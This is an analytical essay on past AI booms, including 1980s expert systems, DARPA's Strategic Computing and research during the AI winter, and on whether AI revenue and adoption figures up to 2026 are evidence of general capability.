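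Feigenbaum used the project to argue for public money at home. According to Communications of the ACM, he presented it as an economic threat and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Politicians were receptive because many people expected computing to matter more than manufacturing soon.

Commercial success was part of the case for DARPA's new programme. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that by 1983 Digital was using XCON, the CBS Evening News had reported PROSPECTOR's molybdenum find, and companies were scrambling to buy expert systems. They think it is no surprise, then, that Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, believed AI was ready to leave the laboratory. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also tied the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan.

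Britain's Alvey programme began in 1983 and cost about £350 million over five years, with a little over half coming from the government. "Intelligent knowledge-based systems" were one of its main research areas, so it too treated expert systems as a basis for further research. When it ended, the government did not fund a successor of similar size.

Fear of Japan also produced the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), the consortium where Doug Lenat started Cyc. Lenat said at the Computer History Museum in 2018 that a 1984 law let large companies pool their research without breaking antitrust rules, and that about 20 of them each paid MCC $2 million to $3 million a year. He said MCC took no government money until its last few years.

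Communications of the ACM, by contrast, calls MCC government-sponsored. Lenat put the consortium's total income at $40 million to $50 million a year, so the $500 million usually quoted for Cyc was probably the whole consortium's income over ten years. That money also had to fund work on databases, user interfaces and a method of storing data in crystals that cheap disks made pointless.

MCC's AI work started from distrust of expert systems. Lenat expected them to fail as they grew, partly because each new rule could take longer to add than the last. By the mid-1990s, he recalled, the Fifth Generation project was "sort of crumbling and failing". MCC's members became less afraid of Japan and stopped funding the consortium, which closed in the late 1990s.

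### DARPA's attempt to buy a general tool

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent an extra $1 billion on computing research between 1983 and 1993. It paid for chips, parallel computers, AI software and three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

DARPA's AI plan relied on expert systems. According to Roland and Shiman, existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second. The plan reflected the faith in more rules and faster machines that Chandrasekaran complained about in 1984.

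DARPA also wanted software that a programmer could take off the shelf, fill with knowledge of almost any subject and put to work. Roland and Shiman call this goal the "generic expert system". Ordinary shells were already reusable, but the new tools were supposed to do far more. They would help collect knowledge, reason about uncertain or hypothetical facts, make plans and explain their conclusions.

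A general tool for building expert systems would have greatly reduced the labour needed for each new subject. The outcome of DARPA's attempt to build one is therefore better evidence about generality than anything in the vendors' accounts. DARPA hired Teknowledge, for $1.8 million over the first two years, and IntelliCorp, for $1.3 million. Teknowledge's tool, ABE, arrived late and fell short of its goals, although it helped to model the pilot's assistant and a Navy planning system. IntelliCorp built a demonstration and put parts of it into its product KEE. Its researchers then worked on separate pieces of a larger tool, but nobody made the pieces fit together. Both companies went back to customizing systems for one client at a time.

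This was an imperfect test. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, thought expert systems owed their successes to clever programming rather than any general principle. He made clear that neither company would get more money for its tool once its contract ran out. The contracts were also small for such a large goal. But expectations had already fallen. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, gave the programme's target as 10,000 rules or more. Both companies also had a strong commercial reason to finish a general tool.

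DARPA's money also made the AI market look healthier. The government had invested partly because AI was selling, and its spending then added to those sales. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp earned income from DARPA contracts, and another firm, Advanced Decision Systems, got much of its income from DARPA and other federal agencies. Brian McCune, a co-founder of Advanced Decision Systems, put its peak revenue at a little over $20 million a year.

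### The vehicle that kept having to perform

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the self-driving vehicle, which used a video camera and a laser range finder to follow a road. The company had to demonstrate the vehicle publicly on a fixed schedule, at a higher speed each time. A failure would have been embarrassing, so the engineers chose safe methods that would get them through the next demonstration. Before one demonstration, they ran more than 400 tests in two months, which left little time to try the riskier software that university researchers were writing for the vehicle.

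The vehicle still improved. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had chosen itself, around gullies, bushes and rocks. That November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic trash cans.

The next day a review panel visited the site. One of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the demonstrations and kept the vehicle as a test bed, then cancelled it in April 1988. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was so big, slow and white that it would make an easy target. The first phase had cost more than $13 million.

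DARPA stopped developing the vehicle just after its best performance, though it was still far from useful in battle. Histories often list it among the failures that brought on the AI winter, but its cancellation is better evidence about cost, management and the lack of a customer than about whether machines were getting better at driving.

### Cuts that did not follow the market

*Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984) relayed a trade-press report that the programme's budget would rise from $50 million in fiscal 1984 to $95 million in 1985. DARPA planned to spend $150 million a year after that. The table compares the plan with what the programme received, in millions of dollars. The last column comes from *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of public support for computing.

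| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing, planned | Strategic Computing, actual | Other federal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49 | 56.6 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 | 94.1 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 | 136 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 | 165 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | 159 |

The shortfalls had little to do with how well AI was working. In 1985 DARPA lost some projects to Reagan's missile-defence programme. A law then forced spending cuts across the government to reduce the deficit. In 1986 Congress also reserved $12 million of the computing programme's money, an amount the table leaves out, for a computing centre at Syracuse University. DARPA's own leaders preferred weapons projects and took money from computing to pay for them.

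AI research lost less funding than other parts of the programme. Its budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million during 1986, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. Funding for work on new kinds of computer fell by almost half.

The timing of research funding also doesn't fit a simple story of boom and bust. Strategic Computing had its budget cut in 1986, while AI companies were still growing, and had its best year for funding in 1988, when Teknowledge lost $10 million. Officials plan budgets well ahead, so any effect of the bust would have come later. The National Research Council reports that the DARPA budget that included its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. By then DARPA had shifted its focus from thinking machines to fast computers for scientific problems.

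These figures have the same weakness as the market estimates. The council's total of $252 million for federal AI research in 1986 seems to include the full $116 million allotted to Strategic Computing, although much of that program's money went to chips and parallel computers.

### Where the researchers went

Companies lured students out of graduate school with $30,000 salaries. Feigenbaum created a master's degree at Stanford that trained people to apply AI rather than do research. When he set up Teknowledge, he invited nineteen other computer scientists to join him, most of them from his own circle at Stanford.

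Hayes-Roth, then at the RAND Corporation, meant to consult for Teknowledge only on his days off. In 1980 he agreed to give the Army a two-day seminar for the company, although his boss objected. When he arrived, he found a telegram saying he was fired, and he became Teknowledge's second full-time employee.

Senator recalls that AI specialists saw themselves as a scarce resource, free to pick projects from many willing sponsors. He suspects this attitude served them well for a while but put off future sponsors. Lenat thought the rush also lowered standards. He remembered an otherwise very smart man who had used an expert system shell for ordinary low-level programming, writing rules such as "if the program counter equals 804, add one to X".

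Some people later moved from companies to universities. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's research, left for Stanford in October 1987 because he wanted steadier funding. *Between the Booms*, a history of AI in the winter years published in Communications of the ACM, finds no evidence that established AI professors left the field in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses.

The main American AI conference, AAAI, changed with the boom. Senator counted 23 papers on applications in 1982, and 19 in a category called "expert systems" in 1983. In 1984 that category had only six. In 1986 the organizers divided the conference into science and engineering, and 18 of the engineering papers were about applications. Senator's counts for the first eight years of the separate applications conference show how often two typical words appeared in the titles:

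| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

During the same years, expert systems disappeared from paper titles at AAAI, the main conference. Titles are a rough guide, since only four of the 23 application papers in 1982 used the word "expert", and the organizers kept changing their categories. Even so, researchers seem to have lost interest before customers did. The drop in titles came in 1984, when sales were growing fast, and the market kept expanding for a few years. People were still presenting working expert systems in 1996.

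### What improved during the winter

Several other methods made clear progress between 1986 and the late 1990s, and most of them earned little or nothing for much of that time.

One was the neural network, a program in which many simple units pass signals to each other through adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that a network with one layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed that limit but made it hard to tell which weights had caused a mistake. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, and changing each weight slightly to reduce the error.

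David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented the method in the journal Nature in 1986. One of their networks learned to tell whether a row of six on-off signals was symmetrical, which a single-layer network cannot do. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. This was a toy problem with no commercial value.

Speech recognition improved much more visibly. IBM's researchers gave up writing grammar rules and used statistics instead. Their program, a hidden Markov model, searched for the words most likely to have produced the sounds it received, given how often each word follows another in ordinary text. Estimating those frequencies required an enormous amount of text. Much of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed into computers while defending itself against antitrust cases.

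By 1984 IBM's system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. In 1997 Dragon Systems, founded by two former IBM researchers, began selling a program that took dictation at a natural speaking pace on a personal computer, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

Carnegie Mellon's researchers had grown tired of waiting for time on Martin Marietta's vehicle, so they fitted out their own van, Navlab. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. Its successor in the early 1990s, Navlab-II, reached 62 miles an hour (100 km/h) on the highway. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. Training adjusted the weights of ALVINN, the university's neural driving system, until it steered as a human driver had when the camera showed a similar road.

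At IBM, Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it compared its new estimate of who would win with its previous one and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer. Tesauro reported in 1995 that, after 1.5 million practice games, a version had lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games.

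Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, at first with examples from the US Postal Service. In 1996 the technology went into commercial machines that read cheques for banks. Yann LeCun and colleagues later described a test on 646 business cheques, in which the system read 82 percent correctly, got 1 percent wrong and left the other 17 percent for a person.

Each of these programs was as narrow as an expert system; TD-Gammon, for example, could not read cheques. But adapting the method to a new subject now took a different kind of work. Backpropagation works in much the same way on steering and on handwriting, so engineers mainly have to collect examples and design a suitable network. They don't have to interview drivers about how to turn a wheel, which most drivers could not explain anyway. Judged by sales, AI was in decline, but researchers were finding a way around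 the knowledge acquisition problem that had made expert systems so expensive.

### Did less money slow the field?

AI progressed during the winter, but the loss of money may still have held it back. Communications of the ACM reports that AI grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. Total attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999. Much of that drop may have been business people who stopped attending, since two thirds of attendees in 1984 came from outside universities. The loss of research posts was more serious, because some of the people who would have filled them never entered the field.

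The cuts left Carnegie Mellon with one test vehicle, though it had offered to build up to five so that other universities could test their software on the road. They also led DARPA to end several experimental computer designs and to buy fewer of the parallel machines that researchers needed to write software for them. Some insiders believe the cuts explain why Strategic Computing did not achieve more.

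Several of the winter's successes also grew out of boom-time spending. Strategic Computing paid for the first Navlab. It also restarted large-scale DARPA funding for speech recognition in 1984, after a gap of several years, and Dragon received its first DARPA contract in 1986. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards gave research groups the same speech tests every year, so the groups could see which methods worked best and copy them quickly. The speech programme later beat the numerical targets in DARPA's original plan.

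The boom also led to spending on equipment. DARPA spent more than $15 million on computers for its researchers between 1984 and 1992, according to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. Many of the early purchases were Lisp machines, which soon became obsolete, but researchers could use the later workstations for almost any kind of AI.

Research during the winter had other sources of money. IBM and Bell Labs could pay for work on speech and neural networks out of computer and telephone businesses that did not depend on AI sales. DARPA also changed what it funded. In November 1988 it said it would spend $33 million on neural networks over 17 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That is about $23 million a year, roughly what Strategic Computing had spent on all its AI research in 1987.

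Conditions also varied by country, so a fall in American software sales did not necessarily mean a worldwide fall in research. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defence, and Canada became a centre of neural network research. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

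More money would probably have brought some of these results sooner, though it is hard to say by how much. Neural networks needed a lot of data and computing power, and computers were becoming cheaper for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Extra grants in 1988 could have paid for more researchers, but they could not have made the personal computers of 1997 available any earlier. Extra money for expert systems might have done even less, since DARPA had already funded an attempt to build a general one.

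### Sales ran years behind research

Expert systems were still the best-selling kind of AI in the late 1990s. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council put their North American market at about $250 million, or 70 percent of all commercial AI, and estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use. By comparison, Dragon and IBM had sold about 75,000 copies of their new dictation programs by the end of that year. Banks bought neural networks as one part of cheque-reading machines, and may not have known they were doing so.

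Ranking AI methods by revenue in 1997 would have put hand-written rules first, even though many researchers had already moved on to methods that learned from data. In language research, statistical methods had begun to replace hand-written rules by about 1992.

Methods took many years to reach the market. James Baker was using hidden Markov models for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon by 1975, but Dragon, the company he co-founded, didn't start selling its dictation program until 22 years later. Backpropagation appeared in Nature ten years before it was used in cheque-reading machines. In 1974, van Melle tried out MYCIN with its medical knowledge removed, but expert system shells of this kind became a business only in the 1980s.

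Three cases are too few to establish how long the delay usually is, but in each one revenue reflected research from a decade or two earlier more than current work. Sales of expert systems could keep growing after DARPA's attempt to make them general had stalled, and neural networks could improve for ten years while they brought in almost no revenue.

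## When are revenue and adoption evidence of general capability?

Sales in the 1990s were a poor guide to which kind of AI was advancing, but revenue can still be useful evidence. A revenue or adoption figure is stronger evidence of general capability if a narrow technology would be unlikely to produce it.

### How far a sales figure should move a belief

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this support and is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the old odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

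Suppose someone living through a boom puts the odds that AI capability is becoming general at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The table shows how four observations would change that estimate. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if capability is becoming general | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales are rising | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
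| Sales are not rising | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 17% |
| One unmodified system earns money across many unrelated tasks | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| No system does so | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |

Rising sales move the odds of general capability from 1:4 to 1.2:4, which raises the probability from 20 percent to about 23 percent. The change is small because narrow products, such as relational databases, often sell well too. For the same reason, falling sales are weak evidence against general capability. If the expert systems boom of the 1980s taught observers little about general capability, the bust should have taught them little as well.

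The system that works across many tasks is much stronger evidence, because a narrow program could hardly manage it. The table still puts the chance at 5 percent if capability is not becoming general, since customers might pay for a while before noticing that the system did most of the tasks badly. If capability is becoming general, the chance is only 50 percent, because a general system may exist for years before anyone makes money from it.

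Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several vendors' sales reports is valid only if the reports are independent. Ten independent reports of rising sales, each with a ratio of 1.2, would give a combined ratio of about 6.2 and raise the probability from 20 to 61 percent. But in the 1980s fear of Japan pushed up many companies' sales at once, so ten vendors' good years were closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

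### What makes revenue rise or fall

Revenue is the product of four quantities: the number of tasks a technology serves, the average number of users per task, how often each user uses it, and the price per use. Here is how changes in them would affect an imaginary vendor:

| Case | Tasks | Users per task | Uses per user per year | Price per use | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 500 | 100 | $1.00 | $1 million |
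| Price falls tenfold, use rises fivefold | 20 | 500 | 500 | $0.10 | $500,000 |
| Users quadruple | 20 | 2,000 | 100 | $1.00 | $4 million |
| Tasks double, price falls to a quarter | 40 | 500 | 100 | $0.25 | $500,000 |

Generality depends mainly on the number of tasks a product is useful for, and the vendor's revenue can move in the opposite direction. Revenue can quadruple because more people use the product for the same 20 tasks. It can also halve even as the product becomes useful for twice as many tasks, if competition forces the price down. Something like this happened to small expert-system shells in 1989, when sales of the most popular one doubled while the category's total income fell.

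How a company charges also affects how well its revenue tracks capability. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic gets a smaller share of its revenue from subscriptions than from charging customers for the tokens they use, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token charges make up most of its revenue. If a model charged by the token needs three attempts to fix a bug and a better model needs one, the worse model may bring in more money for the same repair. With a flat subscription, a customer can find ten new uses for a model without paying more.

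Even the number of tasks can mislead if it covers a company's whole product line, since each task may have its own narrow program.

### Why capability and revenue can come apart

New technologies often take a long time to pay off, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for "general purpose technology". Businesses had to reorganize their work and buy complementary equipment before steam, electricity and personal computers brought large benefits. The internet's big effects also came much later than enthusiasts had predicted in the late 1990s. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong likewise expects AI to change work slowly and unevenly.

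Part of the delay comes from the tasks that a technology can't yet do. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does five hours of it instantly. The worker can finish twice as many jobs, but making AI better at those same five hours of work won't raise output further. Jones thinks such weak links could hold back growth for decades, but that if AI eventually removed almost all of them, American growth could exceed 5 percent a year, compared with an average of about 2 percent per person over the past 150 years. Low revenue in a technology's early years is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks general capability.

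Prices can also be too low to show what a product is worth to its customers. A vendor with patient investors may sell below cost to attract users, so its revenue depends partly on the investors' subsidy. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimated that OpenAI had a gross margin of about 30 percent on GPT-5. On that estimate, customers covered the cost of the computing they used, but the margin was lower than usual, and gross margin excludes the cost of research. Nobody can tell from revenue at the lower price how many customers would stay if prices had to cover all costs.

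Fear of missing out brings in customers who don't yet know whether they need the product. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith describes investors who ignore a company's income because they expect to sell their shares to "an even bigger fool". When a manager buys software to look modern, the purchase is equally weak evidence that the software works, even though the manager isn't hoping to resell it.

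Finally, customers may keep most of the benefit. If a program saves an accountant $500 a month and competition holds its price at $20, the vendor receives only 4 percent of the value. Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies investing in it will capture enough of the payoff to cover their spending. That doubt could be justified whether AI's capabilities are narrow or general.

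### Five tests, applied to the 1980s

A useful test has to distinguish a collection of narrow successes from one general success. Five kinds of evidence do this, at least in part.

| Evidence | What narrow success would look like | What general success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering a new field | Stays high, or falls only for easier problems | Falls even as the problems get harder |
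| Breadth of use without rebuilding | Each field needs its own program or rules | The same system works in unrelated fields |
| Upkeep per task | Each added task brings its own upkeep | One improvement helps with many tasks |
| Renewal after trials | Customers stay in a few well-suited fields | Customers stay in many unrelated fields |
| Agreement with direct capability tests | Sales rise, but scores on unfamiliar tasks do not | Sales and scores rise together |

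The cost of adding one more field is better evidence of generality than the total cost, because a general system may be very expensive to build. Suppose a narrow program costs $500,000 per field, while a general system costs $20 million to build and $10,000 to adapt to each field. After ten fields, the narrow programs have cost $5 million and the general system $20.1 million. The general system looks like a mistake at that point, but it becomes the cheaper choice at the 41st field.

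In the 1980s, the cost of building an expert system for each field fell mainly when the problems were smaller, as at DuPont. Digital needed Carnegie Mellon's researchers again for a second program closely related to XCON. DARPA never got the general tool that would have cut these costs in every field.

Use across many fields without rebuilding the system is evidence of general capability only if the system brings its own competence to each new field, rather than holding only what the customer puts in.

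Expert-system shells, like spreadsheets, contained only what customers put in. Finished programs had their own competence, but only in the field their builders had chosen. This was the clearest of the five failures, and anyone could have found it in 1984 by trying a shell for an afternoon.

**Upkeep per task.** About half of XCON's rules changed every year, and a rule for a new disk drive was no use in diagnosing an infection. An improvement to an inference engine could help every program that used it, but the engine was rarely what limited these programs. Upkeep is weaker evidence than breadth because ordinary software also needs a lot of it, and because the amount depends on how quickly the customer's business changes. A program that advised on an unchanging subject could need very little upkeep and still be narrow.

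Renewals after a trial are better evidence than first purchases because they filter out customers who bought from curiosity or fear. Vendors' income in the 1980s was weaker evidence, because the sale of a tool counted in full before the customer had built anything with it. Gill's survey was more informative because it looked at whether systems lasted, and only about a third were still thriving after five years.

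Renewals are mainly evidence that a product is useful. Digital kept XCON for years because it saved money on one task, configuring computer orders. Gill found that companies often gave up expert systems for managerial reasons, so a cancellation doesn't necessarily mean the system lacked capability. The range of fields in which customers renew is better evidence of general capability than the overall renewal rate. If hospitals, banks and factories had all kept the same system after a trial, that would have been hard to explain unless the system had some generality.

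**Agreement with direct capability tests.** Some expert systems, such as MYCIN, did very well in tests, but the tests used the kind of case each program was meant for. Even on such cases, a good score could mislead, as XCON's did in 1979.

An expert system could not attempt questions on a subject it had no rules for, so its score on a test of unfamiliar subjects would have stayed at zero even as sales grew for most of the 1980s. In speech recognition, by contrast, research groups' results on shared tests improved for years before dictation software sold in any quantity.

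The expert systems of the 1980s did badly on all five tests. Much of the evidence was available before the market collapsed, but their weaknesses are easier to see in hindsight. Gill's study appeared only in 1995, and in 1983 nobody had yet tried to build DARPA's general tool. An observer in 1983 had reason to think that entering new fields took a lot of work, but could still have hoped that better tools would reduce it.

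### Are customers harder to fool than benchmarks?

The best argument for trusting commercial figures is that direct tests also have serious faults. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and developers know what it contains, or at least what kind of problem to expect. They can therefore improve a system's score without making it much better at anything else. Customers bring millions of problems that no developer has seen, lose money if the answers are bad, and can decide each month whether to keep paying.

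A fixed test can also leave out something that turns out to matter. *Interesting shallow round up of reasons* quotes a passage on the possibility that real-world impact requires tasks "we are not even aware of". The passage therefore defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact and treats productivity growth as nearly a direct measure of useful work. XCON's history supports the worry about fixed tests, since its trouble with incomplete orders came to light in a factory, not in the specialists' test.

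Very fast growth makes this argument stronger. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million. Each time revenue doubles, the growth rate tends to drop by a third to a half. A company growing by 100 percent a year at $50 million would be growing by about 25 to 44 percent at $200 million. OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing by more than 100 percent a year after reaching several billion dollars. If narrow products almost never grow that fast at that size, the likelihood ratio for such growth should be much higher than the 1.2 in the example.

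Faster sales growth probably justifies a higher estimate of general capability, though it is hard to say how much higher. People can try an online product within minutes, and investors have given AI companies unusually large sums to spend on growth. Both would also speed up sales of a narrow product, and an enormous market for a single task could have the same effect.

Customers are good judges of whether a product solves their own problem, but however much they pay for it, they have no reason to check whether it could solve anyone else's. Digital's managers were right about XCON, but their satisfaction was poor evidence of whether expert systems would work in banks and hospitals. Customer satisfaction is good evidence of generality only when customers with different problems use the same system.

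Benchmarks provide evidence of capability sooner than adoption does. A laboratory can test a new model in a day, while a company may take years to reorganize its work around one. Good scores followed by varied, lasting use are stronger evidence than either alone, because the scores are available early and developers can't easily train for problems that customers haven't had yet.

### Robin Hanson's argument from earlier booms

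Robin Hanson has probably done more than anyone to apply the history of AI booms to the current one, and he was part of the 1980s boom. In the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls reading AI journals as a graduate student at the University of Chicago and being impressed by Doug Lenat's program Eurisko. News articles were also predicting that AI was about to transform the economy. In 1984 Hanson left for Silicon Valley, "roughly believing the gushy forecasts in the media". He now says he swallowed the hype gullibly. He spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*.

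Hanson's best-known version of the argument dates from 2016, when businesses were excited about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. *This AI boom will also bust* asks readers to imagine an innovation in pipes. If it makes every kind of pipe cheaper, the benefit could be as large as total current spending on pipes. If it improves only the very largest pipes, it may produce spectacular demonstrations, but the total benefit will be small because most of the value is in small pipes.

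He thought deep learning was like an innovation for large pipes. It needed a lot of data and scarce, skilled staff, while most firms that used data to make predictions got most of the value from simple methods and small datasets. An expert had told him that most firms that thought they wanted advanced AI really needed to clean up their data and then use linear regression, a standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Almost everyone who knew the business from the inside agreed.

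Hanson blamed fashion for the mismatch. Managers who didn't understand the new methods told their staff to find uses for them, and the staff complied to look skilled. He thought the losses on these small, unsuitable projects might outweigh the gains from a few big ones.

Hanson's essay also applies a similar test to a well-known 2013 estimate that put 47 percent of American jobs at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. If that were about to happen, he argued, deep learning should already be producing "huge new revenue streams, across a very wide range of possible application areas". Instead, he was hearing that the new methods did less good than the old ones in most areas. He thought self-driving cars might be an exception, but that even the loss of most driving jobs over a few decades would be within the normal historical range. He concluded that the boom would soon bust.

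This was a reasonable inference from the evidence available in 2016. Hanson looked for breadth and did not find it. His forecast went wrong because he expected the technology to remain a specialist's tool for large datasets. Within a few years, companies were selling language models that customers could use without collecting data or hiring anyone to train a model.

### What has happened since 2016

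In September 2019, Hanson still saw nothing unusual about the AI boom. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people in every AI boom had pointed to impressive demonstrations as their main evidence. He accepted that AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was a large step, but he thought there had been similar steps in computing before. He also expected intelligence to come from many tools, none of them fully general, because most of the value in other technologies comes from specific tools.

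Bayesian Investor, a blogger who partly agreed with him, gave a more cautious forecast in *Another AI Winter?* (2019). The blogger guessed that many companies were "cluelessly" looking into AI and that this small bubble had already peaked, but gave only a 10 percent chance of a clear overall decline in AI over the next five years or so. Clearly no decline got 40 percent, and an ambiguous result got 50 percent. There was no general collapse in those five years.

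Hanson made his most precise prediction about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He told the Future of Life Institute that the most direct question about such systems was whether customers would pay for them. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that such products would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years, and a forecasting site put the chances at roughly 50–50. He also thought the boom had already peaked. Paoli (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion* that OpenAI alone had reached $10 billion in revenue by June 2025.

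Hanson was wrong by a wide margin on the test he called the most direct. But he had said that $1 billion was tiny in the world economy and would not amount to a revolution, so he never treated that sum as proof of general intelligence. He had also studied about 900 kinds of American job from 1999 to 2019 and found no change in how fast they were becoming automated or in which kinds were easiest to automate. That is good evidence against a revolution before 2019, but not against one brought about by later systems.

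Later, in Overcoming Bias, he counts four cycles since 1900 in which the stock market and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together, with the stock booms ending around 1929, 1973, 2000 "and soon". He expects AI to take decades to have a big impact, meaning a noticeable effect on economic growth or on how many people work. He would not count millions of people paying about $10 a month as a big impact.

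Three completed cycles are a small sample, and the 1980s don't fit them very well. Hanson treats the boom he joined in 1984 as part of the cycle that ended in 2000, but the expert-systems business was collapsing by 1988, more than a decade before the long rise in technology stocks ended. Dating the end of the boom to 2000 would therefore have been little use to investors in expert-systems-era companies such as Symbolics.

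The later prediction also rests on a different view of the technology. In 2016 Hanson expected a bust because he thought deep learning was useful only for a few large problems. He now calls AI a general purpose technology and expects a bust because such technologies take so long to pay off. A downturn would fit either view, so it could not show which was right.

A downturn may have begun. Krugman reported that by early November 2026 the shares of the biggest cloud-computing companies had fallen 27 percent from their peak. Later that month the Nasdaq, an American stock index full of technology companies, fell 10 percent in its worst week since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, pointed out that the chip maker Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. He thought investors were reacting more to how companies were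 paying for AI, at a time of high interest rates, than to the technology itself. He compared this to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and people used what they had built.

AI shares then recovered for several days (AFP, *Tech firms extend rally as AI trade picks up pace*, 2026). They fell again on December 4, partly because of a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). A company can miss an ambitious target while its revenue is still growing, so even that report doesn't necessarily mean customers were leaving.

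Whether this counts as a bust depends on the measure. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager, running to the end of 2026, that defined a crash mainly by AI companies' revenue. One commenter worked out during the year that the side betting on a crash could no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the thresholds for both 2025 and 2026. A bet on share prices could have gone very differently in November.

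## What do AI revenue and adoption show in 2026?

In November 2026 AI shares fell while AI companies' sales kept growing. The fullest argument for watching the sales comes from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They add together the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which they think make up most of the market for the most advanced models:

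| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

Growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, but here it sped up. You and Bye consider two sources of growth, which are progress, when better models become useful for more work, and diffusion, when more customers take up what already exists. Diffusion usually slows after a few years.

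As a comparison for 2026, You and Bye use the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023, but its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The latest surge began after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Around then, they think, coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision) became good enough for a great many customers. Growth could slow again once most programmers have coding agents, unless models also become good enough at other work, such as large projects or office work in general.

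You and Bye also calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They describe this as reasoning "very naively" and don't offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy. The arithmetic is right, but growth could slow for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as a price war, so a slowdown in 2027 would be weak evidence about AI's abilities. A good quarter is also weak evidence that models improved during that quarter, because, as You and Bye accept, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow.

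They also describe a feedback loop in which revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. Expert systems had no loop this strong. The rules an insurer paid consultants to write did not improve the next customer's program for diagnosing disk drives. If the loop works, today's revenue helps produce later capability, so it is useful for forecasting even when it is a poor measure of what models can do now.

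### How the companies calculate annualized revenue

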